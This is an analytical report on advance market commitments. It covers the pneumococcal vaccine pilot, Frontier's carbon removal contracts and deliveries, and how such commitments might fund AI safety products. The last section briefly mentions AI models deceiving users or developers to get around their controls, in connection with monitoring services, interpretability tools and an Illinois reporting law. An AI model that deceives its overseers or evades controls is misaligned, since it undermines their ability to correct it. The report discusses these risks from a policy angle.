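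Contracts under the pneumococcal commitment awarded $1.31 billion in top-ups. If the commitment was responsible for averting all 12 million DALYs, each cost a little over $100 in subsidy, which is excellent value. If it was responsible for a tenth of them, each cost over $1,000. Neither figure includes the ordinary price of the extra doses. WHO's benchmark for a highly cost-effective programme was one year's GDP per person, or $1,638 in Gavi countries, so even the higher figure would pass. But it would be a poor use of money that could have averted a DALY elsewhere for $150.

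### Was $3.50 too much?

MSF accepted that the commitment had increased supply but thought the manufacturers had profited too much from it. The manufacturers never had to disclose their costs, so Gavi negotiated without knowing what a dose cost to make. Pneumococcal vaccine remained among the most expensive of the 12 vaccines Gavi supported, and countries that no longer qualified for Gavi's help might be unable to afford even the tail price. In ten years Pfizer and GSK had lowered that price by only about 15%. The two companies received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. MSF objected more fundamentally to the choice of disease. It thought poor countries had gone without Wyeth's existing vaccine because of the price, so the fund mainly subsidised two firms that already had the technology.

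Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest price at which a firm will take part, which may be well above the cost of producing a dose. The top-up may not cover the full cost of a plant, and a low price for Gavi may lead richer customers to demand the same. At the time of their paper, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was paying $137, so the companies had a lot of revenue to lose if those prices fell.

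Donors don't know the lowest price firms will accept, and offering too little does far more harm than offering too much. Suppose Gavi had offered a tail price of $2 instead of $3.50. If the firms had accepted, Gavi would have saved $1.50 a dose. If another health programme could avert a DALY for $1,000, that $1.50 would have averted 0.0015 DALYs. If the firms had refused, each missing dose would have meant a loss of 0.063 DALYs. Gavi could have offset some of this by spending the dose's full $3.55 cost on the other programme ($2 for the price, 75 cents for the average top-up and $1 for delivery, less 20 cents from the country). The net loss would have been about 0.0595 DALYs, or 40 times the gain from the lower price. Offering $2 would therefore have made sense only if the chance of refusal was below one in 40.

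The threshold depends heavily on what else the money could buy, as Kremer and colleagues show in an appendix.

| Cost of saving a DALY through other programmes | Highest risk of refusal at which $2 is the better offer |
|---|---|
| $4,914 (three times GDP per person) | 0.5% |
| $1,638 (GDP per person) | 1.5% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

Their main claim is that offering $3.50 was better than offering $2, even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk of refusal. This assumes that Gavi would spend the savings on programmes that only just meet WHO's benchmark of $1,638 per DALY. By their formula, $2 becomes the better offer if other programmes can save a DALY for less than about $650. Gavi's obvious alternative was more vaccination, and the pneumococcal vaccine itself cost $83 per DALY, so the bottom rows of the table seem more relevant than the top ones. If other programmes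 could save a DALY for $150, Gavi should have offered $2 unless it thought the chance of refusal was at least one in four.

The calculation also assumes that a refusal would be final. Gavi could have opened at $2 and raised its offer if no firm accepted, though this would have caused a delay, and firms that expected a higher offer would have had a reason to hold out. But the model also leaves out the effect of price on how much capacity firms build, and including it would favour a higher price.

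The same reasoning led Kremer and colleagues to question the 20-cent charge that the poorest countries paid. Even compared with programmes costing $150 per DALY, dropping the charge would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of vaccinated children by 5%. Dropping it would also have removed the market test, but they thought a commitment for a close target could work without one.

Kremer and colleagues concede part of MSF's case, concluding that at least one firm would probably have taken part for less. Both firms accepted $3.50 even though one probably had much higher costs than the other, and both were still selling when the price had fallen to $2.90. Every 50 cents off the tail price would have saved about $580 million on the doses bought by 2020. MSF is probably right that Gavi overpaid, but that doesn't show that the donors chose badly in 2009, when a refusal by the firms would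 have left them with no vaccine to buy. MSF's demand for cost data follows fairly naturally from the economists' argument, because a donor that knows less about costs has to offer more to be sure that firms accept.

### The Serum Institute's late arrival

The donors had expected competition to bring the price down. The most likely competitor was the Serum Institute of India, which makes vaccines cheaply. Its ten-strain vaccine qualified in 2019 and reached the market in 2020, five years later than expected, at $2 a dose. Clinical trials alone had taken eight or nine years, which the company blamed partly on regulatory problems in India. In 2020 the company won $75 million, or 5% of the fund, which corresponds to 10 million doses a year under the payment formula. Its executive director said he had always expected that maybe a small amount would be left for the company.

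The AMC probably did not bring Serum into the market. The company also had a grant from the Gates Foundation, with a confidential agreement on the volume and price of its supply to poorer countries. This push funding may therefore explain the $2 price as well as the vaccine. The commitment offered little reward for charging less. The fund topped up any price to $7, so a firm selling at $2 received $5 on each subsidised dose, instead of the $3.50 it would have received by selling at $3.50. Serum would collect the same $75 million in total, only sooner, after 15 million doses instead of about 21 million.

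Kremer and colleagues think the money held back for later tenders may have helped attract Serum. But to leave room for a third manufacturer, UNICEF bought less than its own forecast of demand in its first three rounds of contracts, and Boston Consulting Group found that GSK and Pfizer expanded less aggressively as a result. MSF counts shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries and meant that an estimated 26 million children were born without access to it.

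MSF attributes the shortages to forecasts that were too low, but Dalberg found that Gavi and UNICEF had consistently forecast too much demand and lost the manufacturers' trust as a result. Boston Consulting Group's explanation, that contracts were deliberately set below the forecast, fits the early years better, because this can cause a shortage even if the forecast is too high. Dalberg also criticized Gavi for never making clear whether it cared more about rapid supply or about new manufacturers, and said it may have got less of both.

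After Serum's contract, about $200 million remained. The donors divided it between Gavi's pneumococcal programme and an AMC for Covid-19 vaccines.

### What the pilot could not test

The donors chose vaccines that were already close to market, so GSK and Pfizer released theirs roughly when they had already planned to. The pilot therefore can't show whether an AMC leads companies to develop a product that does not yet exist.

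The little evidence from the firms further behind is discouraging. All five manufacturers that Dalberg interviewed said the commitment had not appreciably sped up their research on new pneumococcal vaccines. Boston Consulting Group had found the same in 2015 and concluded that early-stage, technically difficult products probably also need grants and other incentives. David Manheim, another of The Unjournal's reviewers, also expected AMCs to be of limited use for distant targets.

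But the pilot gave those firms a weak incentive. The 73 countries account for only about a tenth of the world market by value, so a company deciding whether to develop a pneumococcal vaccine would mainly consider demand from richer customers. And with two suppliers ready to claim the money, a firm starting research in 2007 could not be sure that any of the fund would be left when it had a vaccine to sell.

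## How does Frontier buy carbon removal, and what has it received?

Frontier pays companies to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently, a much more distant target than a pneumococcal vaccine was. According to Frontier's *Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta, and McKinsey launch advance market commitment*, new technologies had permanently removed fewer than 10,000 tons by 2021, while climate models projected a need for about 6 billion tons a year by 2050. Nobody knew which methods would work on that scale or what they would cost.

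Carbon removal also has fewer willing customers than a vaccine. A vaccinated child benefits from the vaccine, but a company that pays to remove a ton of carbon dioxide shares the benefit with everyone on earth. Hannah Bebbington, who leads Frontier, says in DT Next's *Nascent market* that carbon removal "doesn't necessarily have a natural buyer". Founders of carbon removal companies had reason to fear that they would find no buyer, whereas vaccine makers feared that a powerful buyer would force down their price.

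### The pledge and its members

Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey started Frontier in 2022. Their pledge is $925 million over nine years in Alphabet's copy of the launch announcement, but $1 billion in the copy now on Frontier's site. Both copies say only that the companies "plan to commit" the money. A year later Autodesk, Workday, H&M and JPMorgan Chase joined, and Frontier put the total above $1 billion.

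Stripe owns Frontier, and the founders sit on its board. Members decide how much to spend each year, and Frontier's staff find suppliers for the combined sum, according to Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*. Under Frontier's *How to participate*, a member promises at least $10 million by 2030 and signs contracts directly with suppliers. Frontier describes no escrow account and no guarantor like the World Bank. Until a member signs a contract, a supplier has to rely on that member's reputation and continued interest.

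As a group, the members have largely kept their word so far. About halfway through the nine years, they had signed contracts worth $679 million. But one founder, Meta, seems to have dropped out. It was named among the buyers in a June 2024 contract (Frontier, 2024), but is missing from the buyers in a contract announced in July 2025 (Frontier, 2025) and from Frontier's current list of members.

### What counts as a ton

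Frontier's *Apply* lists eight criteria for a purchase.

| Criterion | What Frontier looks for |
|---|---|
| Durability | Stores the carbon for more than 1,000 years |
| Physical footprint | Does not compete for arable land |
| Cost | Has a path to less than $100 a ton at scale |
| Capacity | Has a path to more than half a billion tons a year |
| Net negativity | Removes as much carbon as possible after subtracting the project's own emissions |
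| Additionality | Removes carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air |
| Verifiability | Has a path to rigorous and transparent measurement |
| Safety and legality | Works towards high standards of safety and compliance, and limits harm to the local environment |

Frontier does not buy from projects that plant trees, build up carbon in soil or make biochar (a form of charcoal), because it judges that each fails at least one of these criteria.

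Someone can check a delivered ton for durability, additionality and net removal, at least in principle. But inspecting today's plant can't confirm that a technology meets the cost and capacity criteria, because "has a path to" is a forecast. For example, Frontier signed contracts under the $100 criterion for direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) now estimates that this method will cost $200 to $300 a ton even at scale. For most other methods, Frontier's estimate ranges from below $100 to $200 a ton.

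### Gas in a pipe, rock on a field

A company that pumps carbon dioxide underground can meter the gas as it enters the well. To calculate how much it has removed, it then mainly has to subtract the emissions from the process. If a plant stores 100 tons while its trucks, machinery and electricity emit 15, it has removed 85.

The subtraction is harder when the carbon comes from plants or wood. Arbor, a Californian company, plans to burn thinnings from timber plantations, generate electricity and bury the carbon dioxide. Whether this removes carbon depends on what would otherwise have happened to the wood. Burying its carbon helps if the wood would have rotted within a few years, but if it would have stood in a forest for a century, Arbor would mostly be moving carbon from one store to another. Frontier therefore excludes biomass that would have held its carbon for a long time anyway, and requires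 suppliers to source their biomass from places where the stock of carbon is growing.

Lithos, another Californian company, spreads ground basalt on farmland. Rainwater and carbon dioxide react with the rock to form dissolved bicarbonate, which eventually washes into the sea. The captured carbon doesn't pass through a pipe where it could be metered, and the reaction takes time and varies in speed with the weather and soil, so Lithos has to sample its fields to estimate how much carbon the rock has captured. Frontier (2025) told its buyers in January that Lithos had spread 300,000 tons of rock in 2024, which could yield 75,000 tons of removal as the rock weathered and Lithos sampled the fields.

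Carbon removal is even harder to measure at sea. Planetary, a company working on the Canadian coast, adds alkaline minerals to seawater through existing outfalls, such as those that carry a power station's cooling water. The minerals convert dissolved carbon dioxide into bicarbonate, which lets the water absorb more of the gas from the air. But the absorption is gradual, and currents meanwhile carry the treated water away from the outfall and mix it with other water. Frontier (2025) explains that Planetary dissolves the minerals before releasing them, which removes the uncertainty about where and when they dissolve. Planetary measures what it can with sensors and estimates the rest with computer models.

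The industry needed protocols and registries to turn such estimates into something a company can buy. A protocol sets out how to calculate the tons removed. A registry has an outside verifier check a project against the protocol, then issues one credit for each ton. Frontier says neither existed for permanent carbon removal in 2022, so its members started buying before there was an agreed way to count the tons.

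The standard contract makes this possible. Under Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025), the supplier attaches a preliminary protocol when it signs and proposes a final one at least 60 days before the target date for completing its preparations. The final protocol must use the highest standards that are publicly available by then and feasible for the project. It must also estimate the uncertainty and reduce the number of credits accordingly, so a supplier whose best estimate is 100 tons might receive credits for 80.

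Three years after the launch, Planetary delivered the first verified credits for adding alkalinity to the sea. It did so under a protocol from Isometric, one of the new registries (Frontier, 2026). Frontier now keeps a list of approved registries and protocols for each method. It adds conditions where it thinks a protocol falls short, as it did for direct air capture under a protocol from the registry Puro.

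### From application to payment

Frontier buys carbon removal through prepurchases and offtakes. A prepurchase is a small order, usually between $250,000 and $1.5 million, that Frontier pays for before delivery. The supplier needs laboratory results and a plan to deliver its first tons within a year or two, and Frontier accepts that nothing may arrive. An offtake is a contract to buy future tons at an agreed price, with payment on delivery. Offtakes usually run from $10 million to $50 million and take up most of Frontier's money. They go to companies that have tested their technology in real conditions and can deliver at least 10,000 tons within five years.

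A prepurchase is closer to push funding than to an AMC, because the supplier keeps the money whether or not it succeeds. Frontier also gives research grants. In January 2025 it told buyers that about three quarters of its offtake suppliers had started with a prepurchase. The small early order pays for evidence that helps the supplier win a larger offtake contract.

Vaulted Deep, which injects carbon-rich organic waste into deep wells, took this route. Frontier's members became Vaulted's first customers in September 2023 with a prepurchase of 1,666 tons. After Vaulted delivered all of those tons, they agreed to pay $58.3 million for another 152,480 tons between 2024 and 2027, according to Bioenergy Insight's *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. That is an average of $382 a ton.

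A company that wants an offtake sends Frontier its planned volumes and a rough price that Frontier promises not to hold it to. Outside scientists then check the method against the criteria, a step that Frontier's *Apply for offtake* calls the first and most critical. Next, Frontier's staff consider whether the team can carry out the plan, whether the purchase would broaden the portfolio's range of methods, and whether buying now would speed up the company and the field.

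Frontier published its standard contract after seven such deals, including Vaulted's. *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* (Bebbington, 2024) explains that the contract fixes the price and volume and describes the project in detail, down to the kind of waste or energy it will use. After signing, the supplier finishes its engineering designs, obtains permits, and has the buyer approve a protocol and a registry. An independent expert must also confirm that the planned volumes are realistic. Once the buyer accepts that the supplier has met these conditions, the buyer must pay for any tons that match the contract.

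Lenders usually release their money only at this point, and construction begins. Once the plant works, the supplier removes carbon, and the registry checks the result and issues credits. The supplier then transfers the credits to the buyer with a signed certificate and an invoice. At Vaulted's average price, a thousand credits would bring in about $382,000. The buyer also covers verification costs up to an agreed limit. Vaulted earns nothing for waste it has pumped underground until the registry issues the credits.

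This sequence solves the hold-up problem for any supplier that gets a contract, because the two sides settle the price before the supplier makes most of its investment. The buyer has considerable discretion in the early stages, since it can object to a protocol or community plan, but the supplier hasn't yet committed most of the construction money. Afterwards, the buyer can cancel only for a few stated reasons, such as insolvency or a serious breach.

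Suppliers get lenient terms. They get an extra six months to meet the early conditions if they explain the delay. They can also deliver less than they promised, provided they exceed a stated minimum. If they miss the minimum, the buyer can leave but cannot claim damages. Bebbington argues that a late ton does buyers little harm, while heavy penalties would scare off people trying to build something for the first time. Robert Höglund, a carbon removal adviser interviewed by Latitude Media, also thought the terms were designed to help suppliers grow. Frontier can still ask for evidence of progress. Latitude Media reports that Arbor has to meet technical milestones before its plant opens in 2028.

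The supplier carries more of the risk that measurement standards will change. If the registry proposes a stricter protocol and the buyer approves it, the price per credit stays the same. A protocol that credits 80 tons where the old one credited 100 therefore cuts the supplier's income by a fifth. Both sides must consent to other changes. Gavi could rule out stricter standards because its tests already existed.

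### Is it an advance market commitment?

Frontier's staff pick the suppliers and negotiate a separate price with each, and a company that meets all eight criteria may still get nothing. Frontier has no equivalent of Gavi's published specification, maximum price and formula for dividing the fund.

The prices vary a good deal. Industry and Energy reports the terms for Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and injects it underground, and Latitude Media reports those for Lithos. Frontier (2024) gives a combined figure for CO280, which captures carbon at paper mills, and CREW, which treats wastewater. ESG Dive puts the contract with NULIFE, which processes wet organic waste, at $44.2 million, and CDR.fyi's *Purchaser Metrics* lists the contract's volume.

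| Supplier | Delivery period | Value | Tons | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charm | 2024–2030 | $53 million | 112,000 | $473 |
| Vaulted Deep | 2024–2027 | $58.3 million | 152,480 | $382 |
| Lithos | 2024–2028 | $57.1 million | 154,240 | $370 |
| NULIFE | not stated | $44.2 million | 122,000 | $362 |
| Arbor | 2028–2030 | $41 million | 116,000 | $353 |
| Planetary | 2026–2030 | $31.3 million | 115,211 | $272 |
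| CO280 and CREW | by 2030 | $80 million | 296,378 | $270 |

These are averages over each contract; Charm's price, for example, falls by at least 37% between 2024 and 2030. The average across everything Frontier has bought is about $370 a ton and shows no sign yet of falling. Contracts signed since November 2025 average about $415 a ton, against $363 for the earlier ones. Frontier may be trying newer, more expensive methods rather than paying more for the old ones, but either way the average price is still far above $100 a ton.

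Frontier also doesn't impose a tail price. Its buyers get the right to a first offer of any extra tons and of tons from the supplier's later projects, but the supplier sets the price of that offer. Under the template's price-matching clause, if the supplier sells to someone else for less, the buyer's price drops to the same level, unless the other customer is buying much more. Neither provision guarantees that carbon removal will be cheap once the contract ends. That probably matters less than it would for a vaccine, because a permanently stored ton does the climate the same good whichever company stored it, while a health ministry that has built its programme around one vaccine can't easily switch.

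The more serious gap is that the product faces no market test by a separate user. Frontier's members are both sponsors and customers, and they don't use what they buy in a way that would reveal a defect. Parents and doctors may notice if vaccinated children keep falling ill, but nobody would notice if a ton of carbon dioxide had stayed in the air. Frontier's reviewers and the registries therefore have to do all the checking.

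Frontier's general pledge doesn't meet the economists' definition of an AMC, because it isn't binding and doesn't entitle any supplier to a sale. Its offtakes are binding, but each is with a supplier that Frontier has already chosen. Frontier has not made the open offer that the Center for Global Development recommended for distant targets, because in 2022 it could not have written a specification that it would have been willing to honour for every applicant. Frontier does sign contracts early enough for suppliers to use them to build, but "buyers' club" would be a more accurate name for it than AMC.

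Because Frontier uses judgement instead of a specification, it can turn down a project that meets the written criteria but looks useless. This discretion could bring back the hold-up problem, but Frontier exercises most of it before the supplier has built anything. It does make planning harder for companies that don't yet have a contract. An engineer who wants to start a carbon removal company can't calculate how much Frontier would pay if the company succeeded, and can only guess whether Frontier's staff will like the idea.

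In an anonymous survey that Frontier described to its buyers in January 2025, 67% of the founders in its latest group of prepurchases said Frontier's launch had played a part in their decision to start a carbon removal company. The pneumococcal pilot produced no comparable evidence that a purchase commitment can draw new firms into a field. But the prepurchase group contained only nine companies, all of which Frontier had just chosen to pay, and the survey could not include anyone who had considered the pledge and decided against starting a company.

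Frontier's members were the company's first customers in 26 of Frontier's first 33 prepurchases and its first offtake buyers in 9 of the first 11 offtakes. That makes it more likely that the money mattered to those companies, although another buyer might have come along later.

### What has arrived

Frontier's *Progress* dashboard, last updated in October 2026, lists $679 million and 1,835,427 tons under contract, with 91,837 tons delivered. After more than four years, members have received 5% of what they ordered, worth about $34 million at the average price.

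Deliveries are growing quickly from almost nothing. Latitude Media found that suppliers had delivered 1,716 tons as of 2024, all from prepurchases, out of nearly 600,000 under contract. The total had reached about 28,000 tons by November 2025 and has more than tripled since. In June 2026 Frontier said its suppliers expected to deliver more than 50,000 tons that year. That forecast looks realistic, since the dashboard shows 63,800 tons delivered in the roughly eleven months to October.

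The 5% figure makes the programme look worse than it is, because many of the tons aren't due yet. Deliveries start in 2028 for both Arbor and Stockholm Exergi, a Swedish heating company from which members agreed to buy $48.6 million of carbon removal.

But some suppliers are clearly late. Lithos was expected to deliver more than half of its 154,240 tons in 2024 and 2025. That is over 77,000 tons, nearly three times what all of Frontier's suppliers together had delivered by November 2025. The rock may be absorbing carbon more slowly than Lithos expected, or the measurements may be lagging. Vaulted has been one of the most productive suppliers, with 12,000 tons in 2024, though some of these may have gone to other customers. But it has to deliver 152,480 tons to Frontier's members by the end of 2027, far more than the whole portfolio has delivered so far.

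Frontier warns on the dashboard that some tons may never arrive, and the totals don't separate these from tons that are late. Bebbington told Latitude Media in 2025 that she had expected "bumpy deliveries" that year and that some technologies in the portfolio would fail. Members pay for offtakes on delivery, so they lose mostly time if one fails. If a prepurchase fails, they lose the money too, but prepurchases are small. Neither failure does anything for the climate, and even the successful deliveries are tiny. Frontier put the whole industry's deliveries of long-lasting removal in 2024 at about 35,000 tons, while the world may need 5 to 10 billion tons a year by 2050.

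Frontier also points to the industry's growth from about a dozen companies in 2022 to hundreds by 2026. It is hard to say how much of this growth is due to Frontier, because another buyer was spending far more.

### One very large customer

Microsoft, which has never been listed among Frontier's members, has contracted for 36.4 million tons of carbon removal, according to CDR.fyi data reported by S&P Global. Frontier's members together are the second-largest buyer, with a twentieth of that. CNA's *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026) puts Microsoft's share of all engineered carbon removal sold so far at 75%. Estimates of its share for 2025 alone range from 87% (ESG Dive) to 96% (BloombergNEF, reported by the Miami Herald). The share varies with the kinds of removal counted, but in all these estimates the market depended on Microsoft's budget.

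That budget came into doubt in April 2026, when Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that Microsoft employees had been telling developers the company was pausing purchases, in one case citing financial reasons. Three days later, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer replied that the programme "has not ended", according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026), but she did not say whether Microsoft was buying less. By June, Microsoft had told some suppliers that it would pause further purchases, and said that what it had already bought might be enough to meet its climate target, according to CNA's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

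Giana Amador, who heads the industry group Carbon Removal Alliance, took a calmer view in Axios' *Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow* (2026). She argued that Microsoft's existing contracts will keep many suppliers busy for years, and that the more pressing problem is that most projects remove only thousands of tons a year. She is probably right about companies that already have contracts. But a company looking for its first large customer is in a much worse position, and Frontier, which signed about $100 million of new contracts in the past year, can't replace Microsoft.

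Frontier counts more than 350 new corporate buyers of carbon removal since 2022. Together they have bought almost 4 million tons, about a ninth of Microsoft's total.

### The 2026 renewal

On 17 June 2026 Frontier announced another $915 million in commitments from Stripe, Google, Shopify, Salesforce, H&M and a new member, the AI company Anthropic. Frontier has not disclosed how much each company will pay. It gives its total commitment as $1.8 billion, which leaves about $900 million for the first phase. But the first-phase pledge had passed $1 billion in 2023. Meta's apparent departure could explain the difference.

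Frontier plans to spend most of the new money, which it calls the Growth AMC, on 10 to 15 offtakes of 8 to 10 years each, running as late as 2040. The contracts will be larger and longer than before, so the failure of any one supplier will matter more. But a supplier will be able to show its lenders a decade of income instead of a few years.

The announcement also added a rule that every deal must show a clear route to lasting demand from public policy. Frontier has three kinds of policy in mind. Governments that require factories to hold a permit for each ton they emit could accept a removal credit instead. Industrial regulations could require methods that remove carbon as a side effect, such as using limestone in wastewater plants. Governments could also pay for removal directly, through purchases or tax subsidies.

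Suppose a plant sells its carbon removal to Frontier's members for $300 a ton and, once built, costs $150 a ton to run. When the contract expires, the plant needs a customer willing to pay at least $150. If a permit to emit a ton costs $100, factories will buy permits instead, and the plant will close even if it works well. Under the new rule, Frontier must have a credible theory of who might pay the $150 before it signs. This is a much weaker requirement than insisting on a law already in force.

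Private and public money were closely linked in the Stockholm Exergi contract. When members signed it in 2024, they agreed on the total they would spend but left the price per ton and the number of tons open until the Swedish government had held an auction for subsidies.

Carbon removal has no lasting customer like the one pneumococcal vaccine had in Gavi. Trellis' *Anthropic joins Google, Stripe and others in $900 million carbon removal initiative* reports that Frontier describes the new phase as a "baton pass" to governments. Frontier estimates that demand must grow from a few billion dollars a year in the mid-2030s to hundreds of billions by 2050, and voluntary buyers are unlikely to pay that much.

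Frontier lists nine jurisdictions that have passed laws to create demand for carbon removal, including Denmark, Japan and the European Union. It also counts the United States, but *As the US Carbon Dioxide Removal Market Retreats, Other Governments Step Up* (Schumer, 2026) describes an American market in retreat. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets voluntary climate standards for companies, will require them to cover a small but rising share of their emissions with removals from 2035.

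If Frontier applies its rule about policy strictly, it will favour methods that legislators already like, and by its own account these are not the ones with the greatest potential. Burying biomass, spreading rock on fields and direct air capture are better understood and already have more government support. Adding alkalinity to the sea, or exposing crushed rock to the air at giant mines, might remove over 10 billion tons a year at lower cost, but both carry more technical risk. Because the rule has this drawback, Frontier has kept some prepurchases, smaller offtakes and grants outside the large contracts. In September 2026 it awarded $2.1 million to four research projects on ocean alkalinity.

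## Does AI safety have the problem that a purchase commitment solves?

A company that wants to sell AI safety products (tools, services or model properties that lower the risk from AI systems) could face one powerful buyer, as vaccine makers did, or hardly any buyers, as carbon removal companies did. Rivals may also be able to copy its best work almost for free, which nobody can do with a vaccine dose or a ton of buried carbon.

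### Why safety products may go unmade

A company that releases an unsafe AI model bears only part of the resulting harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected damage, but the company would bear only $5 million of that damage, through lost customers and lawsuits. The company won't buy the safeguard. Stricter liability could fix this for ordinary accidents, but not for the largest ones. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that after a big enough catastrophe neither the developer nor its insurers could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to take care.

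Copying causes a separate problem. Suppose a safety method costs $20 million to develop and is worth $8 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $40 million, but none of them will pay for it alone, and each can use it for free once somebody publishes it. Trout treats safety research as a public good for this reason and proposes that governments share the cost through "quadratic financing", which adds more money to a project when more companies contribute to it. By the standard formula, a project that gets $1 million from each of four companies receives $16 million in total, while one that gets $4 million from a single company receives $4 million. Trout's scheme is a form of push funding, and the public share comes from fees that developers pay on each model they train, set according to experts' estimates of the risk.

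Some products also have very few possible buyers. A tool for inspecting the most capable models from the inside is mainly useful to the companies that train them, known as frontier developers (unrelated to Frontier, the carbon buyers' group). According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the state's new law counts a company as a large frontier developer if it has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Few companies meet both conditions. A supplier that spends two years fitting its software to one developer's internal systems again risks hold-up, because it can't easily sell the software elsewhere and the developer can force the price down or threaten to build its own version.

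An advance market commitment (AMC) deals directly with hold-up. It can also pay on behalf of the outsiders who would suffer the harm. A sponsor that added $6 million would make the $10 million safeguard worth buying. But a fine or a safety standard might achieve the same thing without a fund, so harm to outsiders is an argument for intervening, but only a weak one for using an AMC.

### What a model of the market predicts

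*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much companies would spend on safety when one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, travel agencies use the model as a chatbot, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

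An agency's cost per unit of output, including the cost of accidents, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the amount of safety data the agency collects, n is the amount the provider collects, and a is what the cost would be with perfect training. The penalty for imperfect training is b, and β sets how fast that penalty shrinks as data accumulates. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, the provider's general data helps an agency less than data about the agency's own work would. But the provider's data helps every agency at once.

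An example with invented numbers shows why the provider does too little. Suppose there are 100 agencies, collecting a batch of data costs anyone $1,000, ρ is one half, and each agency wants the equivalent of 60 batches. If the provider collects 625 batches, each agency can collect 25 fewer (the square root of 625). The provider gets half of the agencies' savings through higher subscription fees.

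| Batches the provider collects | Cost to the provider | Agencies' savings | Extra fees | Provider's profit | Gain to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 625 | $625,000 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $625,000 | $1.875 million |
| 2,500 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million |

The provider stops at 625 batches, where its own profit is highest, although the industry would do better with 2,500. The agencies would be willing to pay for the larger amount, but each bargains separately, after the provider has spent the money. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests subsidising the provider, partly from taxes on the companies involved. An advance commitment would also work. If the agencies jointly promised $3.5 million for 2,500 batches, the provider's profit would rise from $625,000 to $1 million, and the agencies' net gain would rise from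 $1.25 million to $1.5 million.

Yet the chatbots would be no safer. Each agency still stops at the equivalent of 60 batches, but collects 10 itself instead of 35. In Tsoy's model, extra work by the provider makes the product safer only once the provider does so much that the agencies do none. Until then, subsidising the agencies' own safety work or raising fines for accidents would improve safety. An AMC for a shared safety tool could likewise fail to improve safety if the companies that receive the tool cut back their own efforts.

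Competition raises each agency's spending on safety above the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. With ten agencies selling moderately similar services, Tsoy's formulas can put each agency's target at twice that level. This isn't necessarily too much safety for the public, because neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts harm that the companies don't pay for. Competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which can leave them with less reason to invest in anything, including safety.

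Tsoy has no data from real companies, and the model covers only ordinary accidents that become predictably rarer as safety data grows. It excludes catastrophes, where the case for outside money is strongest because no company could pay for the damage. The provider in Tsoy's model can also charge for its safety work because the agencies have to pay to use its AI model, whereas a researcher who publishes a method can't charge the people who use it.

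### What can be counted and what can be copied

Gavi could pay by the dose and tie each firm's share of the fund to its promised supply because every dose cost something to make. Neither term works for a published method, which costs the same to develop whether one company uses it or fifty, and needs no extra production capacity to supply them all. If a sponsor paid for each copy, the supplier could collect the fund by giving free copies to anyone willing to sign for them.

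Other safety products are much more like vaccines.

| Product | Unit a sponsor could pay for | What one more unit costs | What makes copying hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | One completed audit | Weeks of specialists' time | The findings apply to one developer |
| Monitoring service that watches a deployed AI system for dangerous behaviour | A month of monitoring for one system | Computing and staff | The supplier runs the service itself |
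| Secured computing that protects a model from theft | An hour on a protected server | Hardware, electricity and guards | Each server is a physical object |
| Supported software tool | A year's licence with support | Little for the code, more for engineers to install and update it | Licence terms, and customers' need for support |
| Published research finding | None | Almost nothing | Nothing |

Supported tools are harder to classify. A customer could copy the code, but AI developers change their models often, and a tool that worked on last year's model may need a lot of changes before it is useful on this year's. A supplier can charge for making those changes. Interpretability (finding out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour) could reach customers as a supported tool. So could some improvements in robustness, the degree to which a model keeps behaving as intended under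 unusual or hostile inputs.

But the discovery behind a tool may be worth more than the tool. If researchers found a reliable sign that a model was deceiving its users, competent engineers elsewhere could probably build their own software around it. An AMC would reward whoever sold the best-supported version, even if someone else had made the discovery. Grants or a prize would be a better way to pay for the discovery, and a purchase commitment could pay for turning it into a tool that developers can use every day.

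A sponsor could try to get round this by paying the inventor each time a developer uses the method in a new model. Adoption takes engineers' time, so a developer that adopts a method presumably values it, which gives the sponsor a rough market test. But there are only a handful of developers, so the inventor would receive few payments, and the arrangement would be much like a prize paid in instalments.

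A product that is easy to count isn't necessarily useful. An auditor can complete ten careless audits in the time a good one takes, and a sponsor paying per audit would owe more for the careless ones.

### Who would pay?

Frontier developers are the obvious customers, since they control the models. They want fewer embarrassing failures and something to show their own customers and regulators. But they also have reasons to avoid very effective products. Better monitoring, for example, will probably find more incidents that they have to report. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as amended on its way through the legislature) requires a developer to file a report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one of its models has deceived it to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic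 risk.

Developers that pay for their own audits also choose their auditors. The same text forbids developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But it doesn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. If developers ran a purchase fund together, as Frontier's members do, they would write the specification for products used to evaluate their own work.

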